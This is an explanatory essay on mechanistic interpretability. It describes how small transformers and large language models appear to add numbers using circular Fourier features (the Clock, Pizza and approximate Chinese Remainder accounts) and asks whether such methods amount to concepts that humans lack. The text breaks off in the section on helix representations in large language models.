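# Unfamiliar algorithms for familiar tasks: do neural networks that add in strange ways hold concepts humans lack?

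## What separates a new way of computing something from a new concept?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the activity inside a trained neural network to work out the steps that lead from its input to its output. Addition is a common test case because everybody agrees on the right answers and a small network can learn it. Researchers who examined networks trained on arithmetic found numbers represented as points on circles and helices, and signs that the networks add by combining angles, a method nobody had taught them. Whether such a mechanism is a concept that people lack, or only another way to reach answers they already had, depends on the difference between what a system computes and how it computes it.

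A schoolchild adding 27 and 15 writes one number under the other, adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes down the 2, carries the 1 and ends with 42. A carpenter with two rulers can line up the zero of the first with the 27 mark of the second, then read off 42 on the second ruler beside the first ruler's 15 mark. A dial with a hundred evenly spaced marks, numbered 0 to 99, also works. If the pointer starts at 0 and turns through 27 marks, then 15 more, it stops at 42.

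The child, the carpenter and the person at the dial always agree when the total is below 100, so over that range they compute the same function, or pairing of inputs with outputs. (From 100 upward the dial wraps around, and 68 + 57 comes out as 25.) But they use different algorithms, or step-by-step methods for computing a function. Only the child treats tens and units separately, and nothing on a ruler corresponds to a carry. They also make different mistakes: a forgotten carry gives 32, which is wrong by exactly ten, while a misread ruler gives 41 or 43.

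### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for this distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr's research on vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which adds. Addition has the same properties whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. The register adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't change the total, and that returning an item cancels its price.

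Marr's middle level covers how the device does it, including both the representation and the algorithm it uses. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child and a cash register that both carry digits may share an algorithm, although one runs on neurons and the other on transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set, that plays perfect tic-tac-toe by the standard method.

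Marr used "representation" to mean a formal scheme that makes certain information explicit. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary, and each notation makes some information explicit while obscuring other information. With Arabic numerals, a reader can see at a glance whether a number is a power of ten, but not whether it is a power of two. For neural networks, the word needs a narrower sense, which is a pattern of activity that stands for something and that later steps use to stand for that thing.

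The choice of algorithm depends heavily on the representation. Carrying makes sense only with place-value numerals, and turning a dial only with angles, so a researcher who finds numbers on circles inside a network can rule out many methods. But Marr added that even a fixed representation usually leaves several algorithms open, so circles alone do not establish that a network adds angles. An earlier survey, Marr's *Representing Visual Information* (1977), makes the same distinction outside arithmetic, separating the theory of the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, from the Fast Fourier Transform and the optical methods for obtaining it.

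The levels are less distinct than the scheme suggests. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had counted four, including one for mechanisms between algorithm and hardware. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recommend Marr's scheme for AI systems but concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that mechanisms earlier researchers described as rival algorithms are versions of a single, more abstract one, much as two programs can search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. We therefore can't say whether two networks use the same algorithm until we specify how much detail counts.

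### What happens inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has thousands of entries in a large model and 128 in the small ones that McCracken and colleagues trained. Each position in the text has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

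Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe them as routing information across layers. MLP layers work on one position at a time, feeding its vector through simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the simplest design, outputs zero if that sum is negative. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next.

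Suppose the text is "27+15=" and the model treats each number as one token. The model has to produce the answer at the equals sign, whose vector initially contains no information about either number. Attention heads must copy that information there, the two numbers must be combined into a sum somewhere in the attention and MLP layers, and the logit for 42 must end up the highest. These requirements do not determine how the network adds. It could in principle handle tens and units separately, as the child does, or do something like turning a dial.

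### Remainders and periods

The dial performs modular addition, addition that wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. Hours wrap around at 12, so on a clock face numbered from 0 to 11, adding 7 hours to 5 brings the hand back to 0. The residue of a number is its remainder after division by the modulus. For example, 27 has residue 7 when the modulus is 10 and residue 6 when the modulus is 7.

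Residues repeat, and the distance after which they do so is the period. Last digits have period 10; odd and even alternate with period 2. A network can store a repeating property as a point on a circle, by giving the number n the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

where T is the period. Researchers call such a pair a Fourier feature. With T = 10, each step of one turns the point by 36 degrees, so 27 lands at 252 degrees, on the same spot as 7, 17 and 37, and 15 lands at 180. The two angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn and 72 degrees more. That is the place of 2, the last digit of 42. The Clock algorithm, which some small networks appear to run, is addition of this sort.

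One circle of period 10 loses the tens, but several circles together can preserve the whole number. This follows from the Chinese Remainder Theorem: if two moduli share no factor, a pair of residues identifies exactly one whole number below their product. McCracken and colleagues use the example of 7 and 13, whose product is 91. The only number below 91 with residue 3 modulo 7 and residue 10 modulo 13 is 10. This gives a fourth way to do the opening sum, 27 + 15. Modulo 7, the residues are 6 and 1, which add up to 7 and wrap to 0. Modulo 13, they are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The only number below 91 with residues 0 and 3 is 42. Hardly anyone would add this way, though every step is in the textbooks.

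### How researchers tell which method a network uses

Correct answers cannot settle this question, since every correct method gives them. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that, for language models in general, inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence about the mechanism between them. Griffiths and colleagues add that behaviour that fits a rule may come from a process that only approximates the rule very well. Researchers therefore look inside the network, with tools that differ a good deal in what they can establish.

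A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a network's internal activity, such as the last digit of 27 from the vector at that number's position. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. Similarly, a circle in a plot of a network's vectors can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it.

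Finding out what the network uses requires interfering with it. Ablation means setting a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checking whether the answers get worse. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes the objection that both versions push the network far from any activity it would really have. Accuracy may then drop partly because later layers receive unfamiliar input. Even without this problem, a drop does not show what the missing component was doing.

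Activation patching avoids some of this by using activity from a real input. A researcher runs the model on 27 + 15 and on 31 + 15, then repeats the first sum but overwrites the activity at one place with activity from the second run. If the answer moves from 42 to 46, that place carries the first number in a form that later layers act on. The direction of the swap also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), putting intact activity into a spoiled run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting spoiled activity into an intact run tests whether the part is necessary. In its worked example, the first test identified a single neuron, and the second identified that neuron, an attention head and the word vectors at the input. The neuron is downstream of the others, so its intact activity already contains their contribution.

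Patching can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways this can happen: the transplanted activity may be incompatible with the activity around it, one patch may carry several correlated variables, and a second circuit that does the same job may go undetected. The text calls for several results before anyone claims a mechanism. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should hold on examples not used to find it.

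These tests correspond to three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) paraphrase in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information, and if an intervention can make the activity misrepresent, so that the network treats an input as having a property it lacks. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, ablation about the second and patching about the third. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the steps of a good explanation to match the network's intermediate activity, not just its outputs. By that standard, column addition is a bad explanation of how a dial adds, even where it predicts every reading.

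### From mechanisms to concepts

Even if a network passed all of these tests, it could still be unclear whether it has any concepts, because the definition of "concept" is disputed. Philosophers have taken concepts to be mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. A modest working definition is that a concept sorts cases and supports inference, though there are stricter criteria. For example, the concept "even number" sorts the whole numbers into two groups, and someone who has it can infer that the sum of two even numbers is even before adding them.

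A human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. A machine concept is a property or category that a model represents and uses, whether or not any person has it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi picture the two as overlapping sets. People could acquire some of the machine-only concepts with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest, if there are any, alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation and resist translation into terms humans understand. They conjecture that few or no important concepts are alien, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this.

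A network that adds might keep tens and units separate and pass a carry between them. That would be a known function computed by a known method, and whoever discovered it would learn only about the network. Or the network might add by combining angles, which would be an unfamiliar method for the same function taught in school. By contrast, a chess program that sorted positions by some property no player picks out, and chose its moves accordingly, would be using a distinction that no person makes.

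An odd judgement about a chess position can show up in play, where a strong player may notice it. An odd way of adding can't be detected from correct answers, so the evidence has to come from the network's internals or perhaps its mistakes. An unfamiliar method can also contain a new concept, because each step of an algorithm computes a function, and one of those steps may group numbers in a way that nobody had used before. This is possible even when the task is as familiar as addition, but finding a circle in the network's activations isn't enough to establish it.

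The distinction matters to people who look inside models in the hope of learning something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that machines may come to know parts of mathematics and science before any human does. They fear a world that runs on knowledge no person understands, and hope interpretability could help people learn what the machines know. An unfamiliar way of adding would be useful for other reasons. It might help predict where a model will make mistakes, or give people a procedure they could use, but it would not let them work out any sums they can't already.

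## How does a small network add numbers on a circle?

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic got every training example right early on but did badly on all other examples until much later in training, when they began to get those right too. Researchers call this late jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted to know what happens inside a network before the jump, so they had to work out how the finished network adds.

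Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, or 30%. They used weight decay, a standard penalty that pushes a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) towards zero. The network soon got all its training sums right. Its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training sums), then rose to nearly 100%.

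### From numbers to angles

The finished network, Nanda and colleagues concluded, does roughly what a person does with a dial. They called the method Fourier multiplication, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave it the shorter name of Clock. It starts in the embedding, the table that assigns each number its initial vector. There each number a has a place on several circles, one for each of a handful of frequencies k:

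$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The frequency k is the number of times the point goes around the circle as a runs through all 113 values, so the period is 113/k. With k = 1, each number sits a little over 3 degrees past the one before it.

A person with a dial simply turns the pointer further. The network has only the coordinates, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle. With α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b on the same circle, they are:

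$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\sin\beta+\sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

Both need products of a's coordinates with b's, but a transformer mostly adds rather than multiplies. Attention is an exception because a head takes a weighted sum of the vectors at different positions, and the weights depend on those vectors. A weight that depends on a can therefore multiply information about b. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that approximately computed such products. The other two heads mainly made the number vectors larger, and the MLP layer did the rest of the combining.

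Finally the network compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c, using one more identity:

$$\cos w_k(a+b-c)=\cos w_k(a+b)\cos w_k c+\sin w_k(a+b)\sin w_k c$$

This step is easy for a network, because the sines and cosines of c are fixed numbers that can serve as weights. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Adding up over the frequencies gives each candidate its score:

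$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}$$

(In the trained network each frequency also has its own coefficient, which the examples below leave out.)

Take 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 after subtracting 113. With k = 1, the number 55 sits at 175.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.997, 0.083), and 71 sits at 226.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.692, −0.722). The identities give 0.750 for the cosine of the combined angle and 0.662 for its sine. These are the coordinates of 41.4 degrees, where 13 sits, so 13 scores 1. But 12 is only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, a difference of less than two thousandths. The network would need very large weights to turn that difference into a confident answer, and weight decay penalizes large weights. McCracken and colleagues observe that single-frequency solutions exist but networks rarely learn them.

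The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each frequency contributes to the scores of 13, 12 and 29. Of the wrong answers, 29 and 110 tie for the highest score.

| Frequency k | c = 13 | c = 12 | c = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.945 |
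| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 2.59 |

At k = 52, each step of one turns the point by almost half a circle, so 12 and 13 are nearly opposite each other. No single circle clearly separates 13 from every other number. For example, 29 almost coincides with 13 on the first circle, but the two are far apart on the circles for 41 and 52. With the circles combined, 13 leads the next-highest candidate by about 2.4, more than a thousand times its lead from k = 1 alone.

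### Removing and replacing parts of the network

To check that the network uses these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation, a method called ablation, and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The loss rose a lot when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five. The weights that lead from the MLP neurons to the scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without those ten, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

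Replacing neurons' activity was more informative than removing it, because replacement tests what the neurons do. For 433 of the 512 neurons, Nanda and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with the value predicted by a short formula built from sines and cosines of one frequency. Accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose by 3%.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons compute one from the other. This gap matters because a network can produce very similar scores without multiplying a's coordinates by b's.

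### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in earlier versions of the same network by tracking two quantities. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, so it falls as the Clock becomes good enough to work by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, and it should rise as the network comes to depend on the Clock even for sums it has memorized.

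Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorized, and removing the five frequencies did no special harm. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss climbed and restricted loss began to fall, but the network did no better on unseen sums. The researchers call this phase circuit formation. In a final cleanup phase, which lasted until about epoch 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the memorized solution disappeared, and the loss on unseen sums suddenly dropped. The network had largely built the Clock before this drop.

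Weight decay explains the order of events fairly well. The Clock does the same job as the memorized solution but with smaller weights, so a penalty on weights favours it. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularizer. Varma and colleagues (2023) developed this explanation into a theory of competing circuits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the theory correctly predicted two further effects: ungrokking, in which a network that generalizes goes back to memorizing, and semi-grokking, in which the late improvement stops partway. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that grokking was soon observed in networks simpler than transformers, although some researchers had suspected that the transformer architecture caused it.

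Researchers can use this method only after training ends, because they must know the finished network's frequencies before they can look for them earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues concede that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues asked what a network does if its attention cannot multiply. They trained transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59, and fixed the attention weights in some of them so that both numbers always counted equally. The MLP layer then receives only the average of the two vectors, which on each circle is the point halfway between a and b. These networks still learned to add perfectly.

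The example of 55 + 71 works here too. On the k = 1 circle for modulus 113, the halfway point lies at 200.7 degrees, about nine tenths of the way from the centre to the rim. Twice 200.7 is 401.4, one full turn and 41.4 degrees more, which is the place of 13. The numbers 0 and 13 have the same sum, and their halfway point lies at 20.7 degrees, straight across the centre from the first. In fact the halfway points of all pairs that add up to 13 lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the angle brings both ends of that line to the same place. The points nearest to each such line form a pair of thin wedges, hence the name Pizza. In coordinates, the halfway point is

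$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

and after the doubling the score becomes

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite. For 35 + 91, which also equals 13, the halfway point on the k = 1 circle is only 0.014 from the centre, so this circle gives almost no information about the sum. On the k = 14 circle, the two points are only 22 degrees apart and the factor is 0.98. A Pizza therefore needs several circles to handle pairs that are nearly opposite on one of them, a problem the Clock doesn't have.

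A network can roughly double an angle using absolute values instead of multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The match is loose in places (at 22.5 degrees it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71). Two neurons that output zero for negative inputs can together compute an absolute value if they receive the same signal with opposite signs. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated circuit in their trained networks, but it has the same effect.

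"The Clock and the Pizza" compares a network with fixed attention to one with ordinary attention. One test slightly changes the vector for a, then the vector for b, and measures how similarly the scores respond. The responses must be identical if the scores depend only on the average of the two vectors, while in a Clock the effect of changing a depends on b. The similarity, with 100% meaning identical responses, was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the other. Another measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the score of the right answer depends mostly on the gap between a and b. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

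Zhong and colleagues also reduced the networks to a few circles. Using one circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at certain gaps between a and b, as expected from the extra factor. Using three circles, it reached 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the gap.

Zhong and colleagues also blended the two designs by varying how much of the learned attention a network kept. Networks that kept little mostly learned the Pizza, and those that kept a lot mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. Some appeared to run a Clock on certain circles and a Pizza on others. Many networks did neither cleanly. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did roughly a tenth of those with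 two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

### An integral made of neurons

Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP layer to establish that it doubles angles. Yip and colleagues object that this only lists the layer's behaviour. Their explanation starts from two regularities in a network with fixed attention. First, most neurons respond almost entirely to one frequency. Second, each neuron's wave has a shift, φ, which sets the direction on the circle where the neuron responds most, and the neuron's weights to the candidate answers form a wave with a shift of almost exactly 2φ.

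The shifts of the neurons that share a frequency spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up these neurons' contributions therefore resembles the way students first learn to find the area under a curve, by filling it with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The curve's exact area, for an angular frequency w, is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

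where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the Clock's score for c, apart from the constant. (The formula leaves out the factor for the gap between a and b, which is the same for every neuron of a given frequency.) The identity holds because a cosine wave that has lost its lower half is no longer a pure wave. It contains a component at twice the frequency, and weights with doubled shifts pick out that component and cancel the rest.

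Yip and colleagues checked this in 150 more transformers. They also used it to calculate, from the weights alone, a limit on the MLP layer's error, which is a harder test than a good fit on a plot.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled shift in a simpler network without attention, trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron gives a noisy and biased signal, but the shifts are spread evenly, so the errors cancel. The researchers compare this to a majority vote. They explain the frequencies by how training starts, when each neuron contains a little of every one. The frequency that starts largest, with its input and output shifts closest to the doubled relation, grows fastest and comes to dominate. On this account, addition modulo 113 doesn't favour 14 or 52, and a network with different starting weights would settle on other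 frequencies.

The integral also bears on how different a Pizza's scores really are. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that Pizza circles tend to come with a partner at twice the frequency, whose contribution is

$$-\cos w_k(a-b)\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

This is strongest and has the right sign when a and b are opposite each other, where the main circle fails. Zhong and colleagues thought the partners hardly mattered to the finished network, which had 99.7% accuracy with the three main circles and 16.7% with the partners alone. Yip and colleagues argue instead that the partners' doubled frequencies fill the gaps in the Pizza's scores. They think this is why networks classed as Pizzas produce scores closer to the Clock's than the plain Pizza formula allows.

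### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues regard the difference between Clock and Pizza as a matter of implementation. The circle with k = 14 illustrates their view. Its period is 113/14, or about 8.07, so a step of 8 almost completes a turn. The numbers 13, 21, 29 and 37, which all leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 8, therefore sit side by side, 3.2 degrees apart. A number's position on this circle roughly gives its residue modulo 8. The residue is only approximate because 113 is prime, so the textbook Chinese Remainder Theorem cannot split it into smaller moduli.

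A coset here is a set of numbers that share a remainder, such as 1 and 4 when the numbers from 0 to 5 are divided by 3. McCracken and colleagues call a run in steps of 8, such as 5, 13, 21, 29, an approximate coset. On the circle with k = 41, a step of 11 nearly completes four turns, so the neighbours of 13 are 2 and 24. The number 29 is two steps from 13 in the run of eights but 22 steps away in the run of elevens. Only 13 is at the centre of the right approximate coset on every circle. The network finds it by adding up scores, rather than by intersecting sets as in the Chinese remainder theorem.

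The building block of the scheme is what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron. Before the ReLU, its activity is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k(a-s_A)}{n}+\cos\frac{2\pi k(b-s_B)}{n}$$

Here n is the modulus. The neuron's output weights form a wave in c with shift s_A + s_B. When the two input shifts are equal, the output shift is twice the input shift, as Yip and colleagues found.

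McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a modulus of n = 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead above 0.6. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matched the counts in trained networks over a wide range of moduli.

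The evidence covers transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. Simple neurons fit the first layer well in all of these networks, but fitting the deeper layers of transformers also required terms in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. The one-layer MLP with no learned embedding is an exception because it uses about n/2 frequencies instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer changes this.

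The word "algorithm" calls for some caution here. An approximate coset is just a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and McCracken and colleagues prove that any simple neuron responds to such sets. A network therefore fits the template almost automatically once each of its neurons is a wave of a single frequency. The finding that so many networks consist of such waves is substantial. The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem organizes that finding, but apart from the results for modulus 66 it adds little independent evidence.

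### Do the Clock and the Pizza really differ?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They argue that the Clock and Pizza networks share even the shape of their activity. They looked at all the first-layer neurons of one frequency together, rather than at single neurons. If each neuron's two shifts are equal, the activity depends only on the sum of the two embedding vectors, and the points for all pairs (a, b) fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the activity depends on all four coordinates of the two vectors, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They prove that these are the only possibilities, given some symmetry between a and b. A pure Clock, in which attention has already put every pair on the rim of a circle, is not among them.

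They then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. Both gave the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each. The pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. The torus appeared in a design that has no attention and takes in the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

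McCracken and colleagues' own statistics are more mixed. They compared designs using a distance between distributions that is zero when two designs behave alike. Measured by where neurons respond most strongly, networks with fixed and with learned attention were 0.034 apart, while networks that add the two vectors and networks that place them side by side were 0.289 apart. Measured by the nudging test of Zhong and colleagues, the gap between fixed and learned attention was 0.775, more than half the 1.347 between the other two designs. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contained a term in a + b, which requires multiplication. Learned attention thus seems to add a modest amount of the Clock's multiplication to a first layer that otherwise looks like a Pizza's. Nanda and colleagues had needed products of sines and cosines to describe most neurons. The two groups may disagree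 partly because Nanda and colleagues fitted activity after the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted it before.

The scores do not easily settle the matter either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in an artificial set of pure Pizza scores, and that the Pizza formula does equally well on pure Clock scores. Nanda and colleagues found 95% for the Clock formula, which is higher than a pure Pizza would give, but a Pizza with partner circles might come closer. Distance irrelevance separates the two formulas better. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained to add modulo 31 under several learning rules, even further to the Clock side than the 0.85 of Zhong and colleagues' own example. But those networks apply separate weights to the two numbers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found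 high values in their side-by-side design, where the first layer formed a torus. A high value is therefore evidence against the Pizza, but it does not show that a network multiplies the way the Clock does.

### Beyond addition

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Shuffles of a deck of cards form another group, in which the order of the operations matters. A rotation can be written as a small matrix, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used this to generalize the Clock. They proposed, as McCracken and colleagues describe it, that a network trained on any group turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and reads off the result. They tested the idea on modular addition and shuffles.

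Stander and colleagues (2024) then analyzed networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found a different method. These networks sorted shuffles into cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to third place, and identified the answer by which cosets it belonged to. McCracken and colleagues take this as support for their view, since a coset is a special case of an approximate coset. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their evidence so far comes only from the two extremes, the very simple structure of addition and the very rich structure of shuffles.

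*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Clock to multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A network that stores each number's exponent as an angle can therefore multiply by adding angles. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. They had looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order, where a regular wave over the exponents can look irregular.

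### Counting methods

The number of ways these networks learned to add depends on how we classify the methods. If we go by whether attention multiplies one number's coordinates by the other's, there are at least two, with mixtures in between. If we go by the shape of the first layer's activity, the published Clock and Pizza belong together and the side-by-side design is separate. In terms of approximate cosets, there is only one method, which may also cover shuffles. These counts are compatible because each leaves out details that another includes.

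Some ways of counting these algorithms are more useful than others for a given purpose. Distinguishing the Clock from the Pizza predicts which sums go wrong when a network loses some of its circles, because the Pizza fails on pairs that lie opposite each other. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem doesn't predict these errors, but it predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. Philosophers have proposed general standards for when two procedures are the same algorithm, but a researcher can often choose a level of description by asking what the description has to predict.

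How unfamiliar the method looks also depends on the level at which we describe it. Splitting a sum into residues is a standard technique in number theory, and anyone who reads a clock face adds angles. But at the level of single neurons, the same network adds two whole numbers by estimating an integral with a row of rectangles, which is not a method schools teach for addition.

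## Do large language models add ordinary numbers this way?

The small networks that Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues studied were trained on sums that wrap around, so circles were an obvious way to represent the numbers. A large language model learns from general text, where sums don't wrap around and 68 + 57 is 125. A line would seem a more natural way for it to represent numbers.

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues found circular features in large language models too. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* examined GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after extra training. Fourier features in its representations of numbers were critical for addition. The paper also reported preliminary signs of similar features in larger models without the extra training.

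In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tried to follow the whole computation in three openly available models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with between six and eight billion weights. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Every number up to 198, the largest possible answer, is a single token in these models, so nothing in the input separates tens from units, and the models produce the whole answer in one step. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on GPT-J because its MLP layers have the simplest design, although Llama adds much better.

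### A line and four circles

They began with how GPT-J represents single numbers. They ran it on every number from 0 to 360, took the vectors after the first layer and searched them for repeating patterns. The clearest had periods 2, 5 and 10. The vectors also had a linear part, since from 0 to 99 the direction in which they varied most followed the size of the number. (At 100 this pattern broke off, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.)

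Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula, which they call a generalized helix:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\,B(a)^{T}$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods T₁ to T₄ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. (The T above B(a) only turns the row into a column.) B(a) is a list of nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activity, gives each of the nine a direction in the model's vector space. As a increases, the points move along the line while going around all four circles at once. With a single period, they would wind upwards like a spiral staircase.

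The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. The pattern with period 2 disappeared from the first analysis when they included the number 361, although later tests supported it. They chose a period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

The sum 27 + 48 shows how the four circles could work together. The angles leave out full turns.

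| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 48 | Combined angle | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 75 and 175 |

The linear part excludes 175, which leaves 75. In principle the last circle and the line would be enough, but on that circle 74 and 75 are only 3.6 degrees apart. The circles with shorter periods separate them clearly, and on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides.

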